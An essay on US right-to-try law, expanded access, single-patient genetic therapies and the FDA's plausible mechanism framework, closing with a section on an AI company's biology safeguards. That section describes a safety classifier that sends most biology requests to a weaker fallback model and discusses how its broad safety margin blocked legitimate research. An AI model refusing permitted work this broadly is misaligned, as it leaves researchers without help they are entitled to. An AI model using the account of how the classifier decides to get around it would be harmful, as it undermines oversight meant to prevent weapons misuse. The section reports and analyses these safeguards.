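The Alliance also pointed out that the law makes allowances for people in mortal danger, such as letting them use force in self-defence and forbidding others to obstruct their rescuers. The majority thought the comparison failed because those rules protect actions that are necessary to save a life, and nobody can know whether an untested drug is necessary. Only about 5 percent of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. The right to refuse treatment didn't support the Alliance's case either, since it protects patients from having something done to them and does not entitle them to a product.

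Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, accused the majority of merging two questions: whether people have a right to try to save their own lives, and whether the government has a good enough reason to limit it. If she was right, the old drug laws show only that governments sometimes had good reasons to limit the right. Her criticism of the majority's use of history is fair. But even if the patients had won, the FDA could have kept its restrictions if they passed a much stricter test, which they might have, and companies could still have refused to supply the drugs.

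The majority asked only whether the policy was a rational way to protect patients, and found that it was. It told the Alliance to take its case to Congress, where a bill that Burroughs had helped introduce in 2005 had already failed. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2008.

### From a model bill to a federal Act

The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, drafted a model bill for the states, and Colorado passed the first right-to-try law in 2014. In *Safeguarding the Right to Try*, Sandefur, who had helped draft the model bill, counted 37 such laws in 2017. The laws let companies supply drugs that were still in trials, and protected them from lawsuits if they took reasonable care. Like the laetrile laws, they could not override the federal ban, but they showed members of Congress that the idea was popular almost everywhere.

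Sandefur argues that the existing rules are inconsistent. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a disease it was never approved to treat, and about one prescription in five is off-label. Some states let terminally ill patients end their lives with a doctor's help, yet those patients cannot take an unapproved drug that might save them. The off-label comparison is weak, because an off-label drug has been through all three trial phases for another disease and doctors know its side effects far better. The comparison with assisted dying is harder to answer if the patient's freedom is what matters, although a patient who asks for help to die knows what the drug will do.

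Sandefur's main example is a family with two sons who had Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Max McNary could still walk, so he could join a trial of eteplirsen, the Sarepta drug that the FDA later approved over its reviewers' objections. The trial's entry rules excluded his older brother Austin, who used a wheelchair. Their mother believed Max was improving, while Austin lost the ability to dress himself. Legislators understandably found this unbearable, but a right-to-try law would have got Austin the drug only if Sarepta had agreed to supply it. Whether eteplirsen helps boys like Max is still in dispute.

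Forty states had passed right-to-try laws by the time Congress acted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. President Trump signed the federal Right to Try Act, which is named after four patients, on 30 May 2018.

### What the Act requires and what it removes

The FDA's *Right to Try* page lists the conditions. The patient must have a life-threatening disease and consent in writing. A doctor whom the drug's maker does not pay for certifying must certify that the patient has exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed phase 1, still be in active development, and not be FDA-approved for any use. It also cannot be on clinical hold, so the agency keeps one indirect way to stop the use of a drug it considers dangerous.

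Expanded access, the older FDA programme also called compassionate use, serves much the same patients. The two routes differ mainly in who checks the decision and what happens if it goes badly:

| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act |
|---|---|---|
| FDA permission | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Ethics-board review | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Maker's agreement | Necessary | Necessary |
| What the maker may charge | Generally its direct costs, with FDA permission | Its direct costs |
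| Lawsuits over harm | Ordinary rules | Mostly barred, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Bad outcomes | FDA may consider them when it reviews the drug | FDA may rarely consider them |

The last row deals with many companies' fear that the death of a patient who got a drug outside a trial could count against the drug, even if the disease caused the death. These patients are often sicker than those in trials. Sandefur quotes a Goldwater colleague who describes expanded access as "all risks and no rewards" for companies. Under the U.S. Code, the government now may not use an outcome from right-to-try treatment to delay or harm a drug's application unless it finds the outcome critical to judging safety or the company asks for it to be used.

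### How many patients use it

Trump has often said that the Act saved thousands of lives. The fact-checking site FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence and received none (*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, 2026).

The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs supplied under the Act from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The total is at most 21, because a drug supplied in more than one period may be counted more than once. Companies must tell the agency how many patients they treated, but the summary gives only the number of drugs. It also shows that no company asked the FDA to use outcomes from these treatments in reviewing a drug, and that the FDA used none. The protection against bad results has therefore held, but the treatments have added nothing to the evidence the FDA uses to judge these drugs.

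Expanded access is used far more often. In fiscal year 2023 the FDA allowed 2,261 of the 2,288 single-patient requests it received, according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. Over five years it allowed 17,806 of 17,964, or 99 percent. More than half of those requests came in 2020, when emergency requests for biological products rose from 141 to 6,292, probably because of COVID-19. Without that year the rate is still nearly 99 percent.

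The 99 percent approval rate leaves out patients whose requests never reach the FDA. A request gets there only after the company has agreed and a doctor has filled in the forms. Sandefur complained that the paperwork could take 100 hours, an estimate that once appeared on the FDA's own form, though the agency disputed it. A simplified form now takes about 45 minutes. The FDA rarely refuses the requests it receives. In 2023 it turned down 27 single-patient requests, so even if the Act had helped every one of those patients, it would have made little difference nationally.

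Both supporters and critics say the Act helped indirectly, because the publicity taught people about expanded access. The timing of requests only modestly supports this. RAPS's *FDA Approved Nearly All Expanded Access Requests* reports 1,757 requests in the 2016 fiscal year. In 2019, the first full fiscal year under the Act, there were 1,777 single-patient requests. The main increase came later, after the pandemic had introduced many doctors to the programme.

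In a survey of 238 community oncologists that FactCheck.org cites, 46 percent had attempted to use expanded access and 14 percent, or about 33 doctors, had attempted to use right to try. That is more than the number of drugs the FDA has recorded under right to try for the whole country. Some of these doctors may have confused the two routes, but many attempts probably failed.

### Why companies refuse

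Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies "are more likely to say no than the FDA, by far". The Act still lets them refuse. In 2013 BioMarin refused to give Andrea Sloan its cancer drug, although the FDA was willing to allow it, and that refusal would be just as lawful today.

A small company may have made only enough of a drug for its trials. If it supplies more, it can recover its direct costs but cannot make a profit, and no insurer has to pay. Families who can't afford the bill go without, even if the company is willing to supply the drug. Companies also fear losing trial participants if patients can get the drug more easily outside a trial. The Act is supposed to prevent this by excluding anyone who can join a trial, but a company has to trust each patient's doctor to apply the rule strictly.

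Large companies have a further reason to prefer expanded access, because they will eventually need the FDA's approval and so gain little by avoiding the agency beforehand. The FDA may also have information the patient's doctor lacks, such as confidential safety data from other trials, and it can ask for a different dose or extra monitoring. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have both said they support FDA oversight when they supply unapproved drugs.

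The Act changes little when a company has no approval, as a dispute over a melanoma drug showed in 2026. RP1, from the American company Replimune, is a modified virus that doctors inject into tumours. In April the FDA declined to approve it, citing insufficient evidence that it worked and problems with the trial's design. Every patient in the trial received RP1 together with an approved drug, so it was hard to tell how much RP1 had contributed. Some oncologists protested that the FDA had dismissed encouraging results in patients with few other options.

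Singer (2026) argued in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* that the Act was meant for patients like these. The refusal barred Replimune from selling RP1 as an approved treatment, but did not by itself bar the company from supplying the drug under the Act, provided that development continued. However, approval would have brought the company insurance payments and a profit, and right to try offered neither. Patients with melanoma needed the approval because the Act's permission was worth so little without it.

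Singer, who supported the Act in 2018, now says it failed. He would end the FDA's power to block drugs and let independent organisations publish competing assessments of each one, leaving the choice to patients and doctors. He would not force companies to supply drugs, but they would have more reason to, since they could sell them. However, companies run large trials mainly because they can't sell a drug without them, so under his plan the assessors might have little evidence to assess.

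### Jake Seliger's case

Jake Seliger, a writer, learned in October 2022 that he had tongue cancer. Surgery and radiation failed, and in May 2023 surgeons removed his whole tongue. Two months later he had new tumours in his neck and lungs. In a memo written with his wife, the emergency doctor Bess Stillman, he said that "terminal cancer patients like me are already effectively dead". He believed that by protecting him from drugs, the FDA was leaving him to die of cancer.

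*Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information* (Seliger and Stillman, 2025) focuses on petosemtamab, an antibody from Merus. Seliger got it in a trial in San Diego, and it stopped his tumours growing almost immediately. He could think clearly again and go for walks, and Stillman became pregnant. He died before their daughter was born in October 2024. He believed he might have kept his tongue if the FDA had approved the drug by April 2023.

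He may have been right. According to the memo, petosemtamab arrests the cancer in about 70 percent of patients, while standard treatment has a response rate of 20 to 30 percent. These figures may not be comparable, since doctors usually count only shrinkage as a response, and a drug can arrest a tumour without shrinking it. Still, for a man with a median life expectancy of six months, even a much smaller advantage would have justified the risk.

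It is harder to say that a right-to-try law would have got Seliger petosemtamab. Stillman made that case in 2025 testimony for New Hampshire's House Bill 701, which would widen access under the state's law. But the federal Act was already five years old when Seliger's cancer returned, and Arizona, where he was a patient at the Mayo Clinic, had its own law. If the drug met the laws' conditions, Merus could have supplied it without asking the FDA.

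Much of what Stillman describes happened before any company was involved. She had found a small study in which transplants of gut bacteria made an immunotherapy drug work for 40 percent of melanoma patients who hadn't responded to it before. A gastroenterologist agreed to try this on Seliger if the hospital's ethics board and the FDA approved, which could have taken longer than Seliger had to live. Later the doctor refused to use stool from the donor the couple had found, and finally refused altogether, because a complication could have damaged his career. "Somehow, it was less risky to let Jake die," Stillman told the legislators. In this case the rules did harm by making a doctor afraid to offer the treatment, without the FDA having to reject it.

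Then they had to find a trial. Ten doctors searched the government's trial register for them and each sent back a list of the five best matches, but no trial appeared on more than one list. Many hospitals would not say whether a place was free until Seliger had travelled there for an appointment, though he could barely walk to the bathroom. Of the twenty sites the couple identified, eight would screen him by video. He got a place through his seventh appointment.

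Two of the memo's three proposals address these problems: a better register and permission for video appointments across state lines. Neither requires a lower safety threshold, and they would probably have saved Seliger more time than a right-to-try law. The third is a provisional market in drugs that have passed early safety tests, for terminally ill patients who cannot join a trial. The FDA could require companies to supply these patients if they want to continue towards approval, and doctors would have to report the results. The couple offered this as an alternative to "the usual 'right to try' legislation". The supply requirement would deal with the refusals that make the Act so weak, but a small company might abandon a drug if it had to supply every eligible patient.

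### The bioethicists' objections

Many bioethicists opposed the Act. Alison Bateman-House, who helps lead a New York University group on access to unapproved drugs, told FactCheck.org that some patients may well have benefited from the publicity around the law, but only by asking for something "they had had access to all along". If the FDA hardly ever blocked access, the Act removed the agency's safety checks and gave patients almost no new access to drugs.

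Those checks matter most when the person offering the drug is careless or dishonest. Lurie told the Senate in 2016 that FDA review protects desperate patients from exploitation by "unscrupulous individuals". The American Society of Clinical Oncology also opposed the laws, saying they ignored protections for patients without improving access. An ethics board can also ask whether a patient has understood the odds.

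The evidence so far better supports critics who call the Act useless than those who call it dangerous. Few drugs have been used under it and most large companies avoid it, so it has had little opportunity to cause harm. Outsiders also would not easily notice any harm, because patient numbers are not published. The danger would grow if the law gave companies a good commercial reason to agree to patients' requests.

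### Laws that reach further

In 2023 Montana dropped the requirement in its right-to-try law that a patient be terminally ill, so that a consenting adult could seek almost any drug that had passed phase 1. In 2025, with support from people who hope to slow ageing, it created a licence for clinics that offer such treatments. The clinics must spend 2 percent of their yearly profits on access for Montana residents.

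This changes both halves of the argument for right to try. A healthy 45-year-old who takes an unproven drug against ageing has far more to lose than a dying patient. A clinic with paying customers also has a motive to supply drugs, whereas Merus and Replimune did not. The federal Act still covers only life-threatening diseases. A Montana clinic that gives unapproved drugs from out of state to people without such diseases is therefore in much the same position as a laetrile clinic in the 1970s, with the state's permission but no exemption from federal law.

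Other states have widened their laws to cover treatments designed around one patient's genes. The 2018 Act requires a completed phase 1 trial, which makes no sense for such a treatment because there is nobody else to test it on. The Goldwater Institute wrote a second model bill for these treatments. Arizona adopted it in 2022, other states followed, and Georgia's legislature took up its own version, the Hope for Georgia Patients Act, in 2025.

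Goldwater now wants Congress to pass a federal law it calls Right to Try 2.0. In Goldwater's own poll, 90 percent of respondents said it was important for patients with terminal or rare diseases to get promising treatments before full approval. The physician Céline Gounder, in *Medical freedom is a market, and it is selling you control*, points out that almost nobody would say no to such a question. Under the bill, Gounder writes, families would still have to pay, companies could still refuse, and patients could not sue if the treatment went wrong.

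Gounder mainly objects that right-to-try laws would not require anyone to collect data. AIDS activists wanted early access that would also help show whether treatments worked. Gounder contrasts this with how the United States used convalescent plasma, taken from people who had recovered from COVID-19. More than 100,000 patients received it through an expanded-access programme, while the country largely failed to run the randomised trials that could have shown whether it worked. The example also counts against expanded access, which Gounder defends, because the programme had FDA permission and still did not establish whether plasma worked.

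A treatment made for one person can never be tested in a randomised trial of that size. But doctors could still report what they gave each patient and what happened, so that the next family with a similar mutation would have some evidence to consider.

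## Treatments built for one patient

A randomised trial compares two groups of similar people, so it cannot test a treatment for a mutation that only one person has. Doctors can sometimes run a trial within one patient by switching between a drug and a placebo in random order, but only if the disease is stable and the drug wears off quickly. Most bespoke therapies treat children who are getting steadily worse, and their effects last for months or for life.

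Developers therefore rely on both what they know about how the mutation causes the disease and the patient's condition before and after treatment. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 percent of patients would improve noticeably without treatment and 60 percent would on a treatment that works. If developers initially gave the treatment a 10 percent chance of working, one patient's improvement would raise that chance to 57 percent. If they started at 60 percent because they understood the mechanism well, the same improvement would raise it to 95 percent.

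The course of the untreated disease matters just as much. In a disease with good and bad months, half of all untreated patients might look better at the next visit. One patient's improvement would then raise the chance that the treatment works from 60 to only 64 percent.

### Milasen

Mila Makovec, a girl from Colorado, was going blind at six when doctors diagnosed Batten disease, an inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells. Few children with her form live beyond their late teens. A child develops that form only if both copies of the *CLN7* gene are faulty, and early tests found a fault in just one of Mila's. Her mother, Julia Vitarello, appealed for help online, and in January 2017 the appeal reached Timothy Yu, a neurologist at Boston Children's Hospital.

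Yu's team sequenced Mila's whole genome and found about 2,000 extra letters of DNA in her other copy of the gene. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA, cuts out the parts it doesn't need and splices the rest together. The extra DNA contained a false splicing signal, so Mila's cells joined the RNA in the wrong place and stopped building the protein too early.

The team designed an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand that sticks to a chosen piece of RNA, to cover the false signal, and named it milasen. It raised the ratio of normal to faulty splicing in Mila's cells by a factor of 2.5 to 3, according to *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders*, and rats tolerated it well. The team had the drug nine months after finding the mutation, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *Made-to-order therapies get a boost with new FDA guidelines*. The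 FDA allowed its use under expanded access, and Mila received her first dose in January 2018.

Doctors injected milasen into the fluid around her spine. They started with 3.5 milligrams and raised the dose about every two weeks until it reached 42 milligrams, then gave an injection roughly every three months. The manufacturer had made 18 grams, enough for more than 400 of the largest doses, so most of the expense came from designing and testing the drug. Vitarello's charity, Mila's Miracle Foundation, raised about $3 million for milasen and related research.

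Mila's seizures became shorter and less frequent. *Patient-Customized Oligonucleotide Therapy for a Rare Genetic Disease* (2019), the team's own account, reports no serious side effects and a reduction in seizures in both her parents' records and electrical recordings of her brain. The recordings matter because parents who have raised millions for a drug have a strong reason to see an improvement. Milasen did not restore her sight, and she died in February 2021, aged ten. The drug probably worked as its designers intended, but it came too late to save her, and one case cannot show whether it lengthened her life.

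### KJ Muldoon

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to dispose of the ammonia left over from digesting protein. According to Topol's *The First Human to Undergo In Vivo CRISPR 2.0 Personalized Genome Editing*, the disease affects about one in 1.3 million births and kills about half of the affected infants. Survivors often have brain damage. Doctors gave KJ a low-protein diet and drugs to remove ammonia, and put him on the waiting list for a liver transplant when he was five months old.

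KJ was lucky to be treated at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas of the hospital and Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania had been working on custom gene editing since 2023, according to Penn Medicine, so they had most of the method ready before he was born. They needed about six months to adapt it to him.

A single wrong letter in KJ's *CPS1* gene made his cells stop building the enzyme halfway. The team used a base editor, a molecule that changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. A guide RNA leads the editor to the right place in the genome. The researchers packed the guide, along with RNA instructions for making the editor, into tiny fat particles that the liver takes up from the blood. They tested the treatment in cells, mice and monkeys, and it corrected 42 percent of liver cells in the mice.

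The FDA cleared the application within a week. KJ received a very low first dose in February 2025 and two larger ones in March and April. He could then eat more protein while taking half his previous dose of medicine, and he had ordinary childhood infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia. He went home in June. Musunuru told reporters the cost was not far from that of a liver transplant, which averages more than $800,000 with related care. Several companies had donated materials and work.

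This is better evidence than one patient usually provides, because an infant with this disease does not normally start to tolerate more protein on less medicine. But KJ still needed some medicine. Nobody knows how many of his cells carry the correction, because his doctors did not take a liver sample, which would have been risky. If the editor also changed DNA elsewhere, the consequences could take years to appear.

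### The deaths of Terry Horgan and Valeria Schenkel

Terry Horgan, who had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, died in 2022 at 27 after receiving a treatment that nobody else had ever taken. His brother Rich had founded a charity, Cure Rare Disease, to develop it.

Horgan lacked the part of the dystrophin gene that switches it on in muscle, but he still had the switch that works in the brain. His treatment used a form of CRISPR that cannot cut DNA, designed to attach to the brain's switch and turn it on in his muscles. This had worked in mice. A virus carried the treatment into his body, at a dose of 100 trillion particles per kilogram.

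His heartbeat became irregular the next day. On the fifth day fluid was pressing on his heart, on the sixth his lungs failed and his heart stopped, and on the eighth he died. *Researchers link death in gene-editing study to a virus* (Ungar, 2023) reported that researchers concluded he had probably reacted to the virus rather than to CRISPR. His muscles contained no detectable trace of the CRISPR protein, so the trial could not show whether the idea works in people.

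Delay may have contributed to Horgan's death. Doctors took the muscle sample for the project in 2018, four years before the treatment was ready. By 2022 he had about a third of normal lung capacity and may have been too frail to survive the reaction. Design, manufacturing and animal tests, rather than FDA review, took up most of those four years.

Valeria Schenkel had epilepsy caused by a mutation in the *KCNT1* gene. She had dozens of seizures a day and could not sit up or speak, according to Global Genes, and half of children with her condition die by the age of three. Yu's team made her an antisense drug, valeriasen, to reduce production of the overactive protein. Her seizures became less frequent at first. But *Preparing for Patient-Customized N-of-1 Antisense Oligonucleotide Therapy to Treat Rare Diseases* reports that she developed hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid in the brain, and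 died of it 12 months after treatment began.

A second girl on valeriasen, Lucy Greenblott, also developed hydrocephalus. Esanum's *Rare neurological diseases* quotes her father asking afterwards, "Did she have to endure any more than she already did?" *From Genomic Diagnosis to Personalized RNA Medicine* puts the drug's safety testing at ten weeks. Testing that short could easily miss a harm that appears only after months of repeated doses.

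In both cases the developers understood the mutation well, but they could not have foreseen the harm from that knowledge. Horgan probably died of a reaction to the delivery method, and the hydrocephalus was a side effect that nobody had predicted from the gene. A clear mechanism is a good reason to expect a benefit but much weaker evidence of safety.

Starting with a low dose helps, as it did with Mila and KJ. That was hardly possible for Horgan, because a patient's immune system attacks such a virus after one exposure, so doctors usually get only one chance to give it. Valeriasen is more troubling because it belonged to the same family of drugs as milasen, which had caused no serious side effects.

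Other children have done well on antisense drugs. In July 2026 researchers described two children with epilepsy caused by mutations in another gene, *SCN2A*. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that the children had fewer seizures, better development and no serious side effects from the drugs. According to the SCN2A Foundation's *What Is an Individualized SCN2A ASO?*, one of the children, a boy whom doctors had referred to hospice at two, took his first independent steps at 15.

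### The plausible mechanism framework

Under expanded access, the route that Mila and KJ took, each new child needs a new application and new donors. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 12 November 2025, Prasad and Makary proposed a route to full approval called the plausible mechanism pathway. The FDA published draft guidance on 23 February 2026, and it was still a draft in June.

The guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), has five conditions. The FDA wrote them with cases like KJ's in mind, and milasen meets most of them:

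| Condition | KJ Muldoon | Milasen |
|---|---|---|
| A specific abnormality clearly causes the disease | One wrong letter in *CPS1* | Extra DNA in *CLN7* |
| The treatment acts on that cause or close to it | Editor corrects the letter | Drug covers the false splicing signal |
| Doctors know how the disease develops without treatment | About half of affected infants die | Children steadily lose sight, speech and movement |
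| Tests confirm that the treatment reached its target | 42 percent of liver cells corrected in mice | Normal splicing rose in Mila's own cells |
| The patient's condition or outlook improves | More protein on less medicine | Fewer seizures, but the disease continued |

The legal standard stays the same, and the FDA expects to accept one study plus confirmatory evidence, such as proof that the drug acted on its target. Unusually, the study may be the first time anyone takes the drug, and the patient's own medical history may serve as the control. Developers should therefore start recording symptoms as soon as they identify a patient, while they are still making the drug. They must set out beforehand what they will measure and explain why a randomised trial is not feasible.

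If the change after treatment is rapid, dramatic and unlikely to have happened by itself, the FDA may accept a comparison with what doctors would have expected without treatment. For a slowly progressing disease, it will probably want detailed records of untreated patients. AMT-130's reviewers had doubts about this kind of comparison, and an unsuitable one is even harder to spot with a single patient.

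Prasad and Makary also wanted more than one success. The FDA would move towards approval once a manufacturer had successfully treated several consecutive patients with different bespoke therapies (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA leaders propose new ‘plausible mechanism’ pathway for bespoke medicines*). If each patient had a 5 percent chance of improving anyway, the chance of three in a row improving by luck would be 1 in 8,000. The patients have to be consecutive because a developer who had treated sixty could otherwise present the three who did best. Neither the article nor the draft specifies how many patients are needed, and BioCentury's *Makary's plausible mechanism pathway praised as positive step, criticized for vagueness* (2025) recorded complaints about such vagueness. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still saw significant open questions after the draft came out.

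### One approval for many mutations

To treat another child with a different mutation in the same gene, a developer may need to change only the base editor's guide RNA. Under the draft, a single application can cover several such versions of the editor, and one trial can test them together.

After approval, the developer could add versions of the editor for mutations that nobody in the trial had. It would have to show in the laboratory that each new version corrects its mutation, and check for changes elsewhere in the genome. A child who needs one of these versions would not have to wait for another trial. At the launch, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that a disease with a hundred mutations in one gene "will no longer require 100 clinical trials", Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway for ultra-rare disease therapies*.

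This is the framework's most valuable idea, because it spreads the cost of development over many patients and lets doctors learn more about the shared parts from each one. It suits gene editors better than antisense drugs, because changing an antisense drug's sequence changes the whole molecule. Valeriasen shows that a drug from a familiar chemical family can still have unexpected effects. The FDA would still accept shorter animal testing for antisense drugs from well-studied families.

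### What developers must report afterwards

Approving a treatment after testing it on a handful of patients leaves most questions about its safety unanswered. If five people take it and none has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If 300 people take it with no serious reactions, that upper limit falls to about 1 percent.

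The FDA says it will probably make companies collect more safety data after approval. It may also ask whether the benefit lasts and want long follow-up of people with edited genes. If the approval is based on a surrogate endpoint, the usual rules for accelerated approval apply, including the confirmatory trial.

The draft only encourages developers to share data with each other, and suggests that consent forms let researchers reuse a patient's data. A company could report a side effect to the FDA while a team building a similar drug for another child knows nothing about it. The teams that treated Horgan and Valeria made their findings public, and later patients are safer for it. A stronger duty to publish would be a small burden on developers compared with another trial, and would help the next family more than most of the draft's other recommendations.

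### Families as developers

Companies have little reason to make a drug for one customer, so parents often start the work themselves. Susannah Rosen has KAND, a disorder that damages the nervous system. Her doctor advised her parents to look for other patients. They started a foundation in 2017, found 400 people worldwide with the disorder and raised $2 million for research, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *Personalized ASO Provides Improvements for a Girl with KAND* (2024). In October 2022, Susannah became the first person to take a drug designed for KAND. She had fewer seizures, and her thinking improved. The charity n-Lorem, which makes antisense drugs for people with extremely rare mutations, paid for the treatment.

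Glenn and Cara O'Neill helped create a treatment for a whole disease. Their daughter Eliza has Sanfilippo syndrome, an inherited disorder that destroys the brain in childhood. Her parents raised millions of dollars, much of it through an online video. They kept the family in isolation for nearly two years because a common viral infection could have made Eliza ineligible for the gene therapy trial. She received the treatment in 2016.

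The FDA rejected the therapy in July 2025 over manufacturing questions, one of several decisions that frustrated rare-disease families that year. BioSpace's *Rare Disease Experts See Futility in FDA's Proposed Framework* (2025) contrasts such rejections with Makary's promises of speed. The agency approved the therapy in 2026, about ten years after Eliza's infusion. Lupkin's *How one family gave a critical boost to gene therapy research* (2026) credits the family's support with helping to make it possible.

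Matt and Kristen Wilsey's daughter Grace has NGLY1 deficiency, a disorder of the nervous system and other organs that scientists first described in 2012. The Wilseys set up a research foundation and then a company, Grace Science, which has taken a gene therapy for the disease into human trials. Vitarello also co-founded a company to make individualised drugs after Mila's death. Some patients and relatives now use AI to do part of the treatment design themselves.

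A parent who runs the project is more driven than a company, but also judges the risk to their own child while paying for the science, and may find it very hard to stop. Horgan was an adult and consented for himself, but Mila, KJ and Valeria were too young to consent. The FDA's framework therefore keeps outside checks, including approval by an ethics board and extra rules for children, whereas state laws on individualised treatments are designed to bypass the agency. Outside checks do not guarantee safety, since both the FDA and an ethics board had reviewed Horgan's treatment.

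### Who is left out

Very few families can raise $2 million. Those who can tend to have rich friends, professional skills or a child whose story spreads online, none of which depends on medical need. Charities such as n-Lorem help some of the families who can't. Approving these treatments could help more of them, because insurers are much more likely to pay for an approved product than for an experiment. This is a good reason to want a route to approval rather than more expanded access.

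Other patients are excluded for biological reasons. The framework covers only diseases with a clear molecular cause, so it cannot help a child whom doctors cannot diagnose. Fat particles carry gene editors into the liver easily, but the brain and muscles are much harder to reach, which is partly why Horgan needed so much virus. Timing also matters, because treatment can rarely restore what a patient has already lost. KJ's team had started work before his birth, while Mila's team started when she was already going blind.

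Companies also need to earn money from these treatments. At the launch, Makary pointed to priority vouchers. A company can receive one when the FDA approves certain rare-disease drugs, and can sell it for $100 million or more. That may pay for the first approval, but probably not for extending it later to one more child's mutation.

### A lower threshold or a different test

Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, said at the February launch that the agency's standards had not changed. She was formally right, because one trial was becoming the default for all drugs anyway, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) points out. Arnold & Porter's *FDA's New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway” and Other Initiatives To Expedite Approval* (2025) quotes a former head of the drug centre who thought randomised trials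 and the usual statistical limit were not "fit for purpose" in small rare-disease trials.

This description is fair for a patient like KJ. Requiring a randomised trial would not have produced better evidence about his treatment, because nobody could have run one. The framework replaces that impossible test with one that a useless treatment could still fail. It does lower the safety threshold, though, because the FDA would let companies sell products that very few people have taken. That may be reasonable for a child who would otherwise die, by the same reasoning that favours gambling on a possible cure.

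The exception could spread too far. Prasad and Makary wrote that the pathway might later cover common diseases without a proven treatment, but a randomised trial is usually possible for those. Makary also said at the launch that seeing "something amazing right in front of your eyes" is "a type of evidence". Such observations are evidence, but laetrile's supporters had them too. The draft is narrower and covers only small groups of patients for whom a randomised trial is typically not feasible. Huntington's disease also has a single known genetic cause, but it has enough patients for a trial, so AMT-130 would not qualify on its mechanism alone.

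The FDA's next step, the Rare Disease Framework Initiative, launched on 14 October 2026 and covers rare diseases in general. The evidence it requires would depend on the disease, the type of product, patients' needs and what small groups can realistically provide, according to FDA (2026). The agency published a white paper and held a public meeting on 28 October. In FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), Kyle Diamantas, then the acting commissioner, wrote that 75 members of the rare-disease community had given feedback and that nearly 95 percent of rare-disease patients have no approved treatment. Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that an analyst hoped the initiative would leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

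Kennedy and Diamantas both promised to keep the FDA's rigorous standards. But American law counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and many such diseases have enough patients for a randomised trial. Duchenne and ALS both meet this definition, and trials in both have shown that some drugs did not work. If the initiative excuses companies from trials they could have run, it will lower the threshold for those diseases, even if the FDA says it has kept its standards.

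## Pressure on the biology safeguards of AI models

In AI, people who want a lower safety threshold have to persuade a company rather than a regulator. In the summer of 2026 many people tried this with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public, but sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Two months later it let Fable 5 answer most of those questions, though not the ones that matter most for developing drugs.

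### Why Anthropic blocked almost all of biology

At the launch, Anthropic said that its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer most biology and chemistry requests and the cybersecurity requests that safeguards flagged, and that users would see a notice whenever this happened. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model as the one launched, with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Some biomedical researchers were to follow within weeks.

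Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it worried that well-funded attackers would try to use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

Its main example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry many gene therapies into the body. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished candidates, so the models could not have learned the answers from published work. Mythos models, which had not been trained for the task, did better than AI systems built specifically for proteins. A team designing a gene therapy for Duchenne would want this skill, and someone trying to modify a dangerous virus might want it too.

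This evidence of danger is indirect, because adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease and Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest trait to predict in this setting. In August, the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) made the stronger claim that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. It also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes.

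Anthropic could have held the model back until it had better safeguards, but it estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Choosing a broad block over a delay made little difference to biologists, who would have had to keep using Opus either way, but it let programmers and lawyers get Fable 5 sooner. The block left biologists worse off only in comparison with a third option, a launch with narrower safeguards, which Anthropic rejected because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

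### How the classifier decides

To build the safety classifier behind the block, Anthropic writes rules, which it calls a constitution, to separate permitted from restricted content. It then produces training examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them. When the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

A vaccine developer and an attacker can send the same request. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research, so Anthropic blocks dual-use requests as well as clearly harmful ones.

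The classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but too similar to dual-use ones for it to separate reliably. These requests make up the safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised requests but also produces more false positives. At launch, the margin covered almost everything in biology.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, explains that the classifiers read connected files, search results and the model's memory as well as the user's own words. A laboratory report attached to the conversation could therefore trigger a fallback even if the patient's question is harmless.

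### What the block cost

Anthropic reported that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so the rate among biology sessions could have been much higher. If 4 percent of sessions had concerned biology, the classifier could have interrupted all of them without the overall rate reaching 5 percent.

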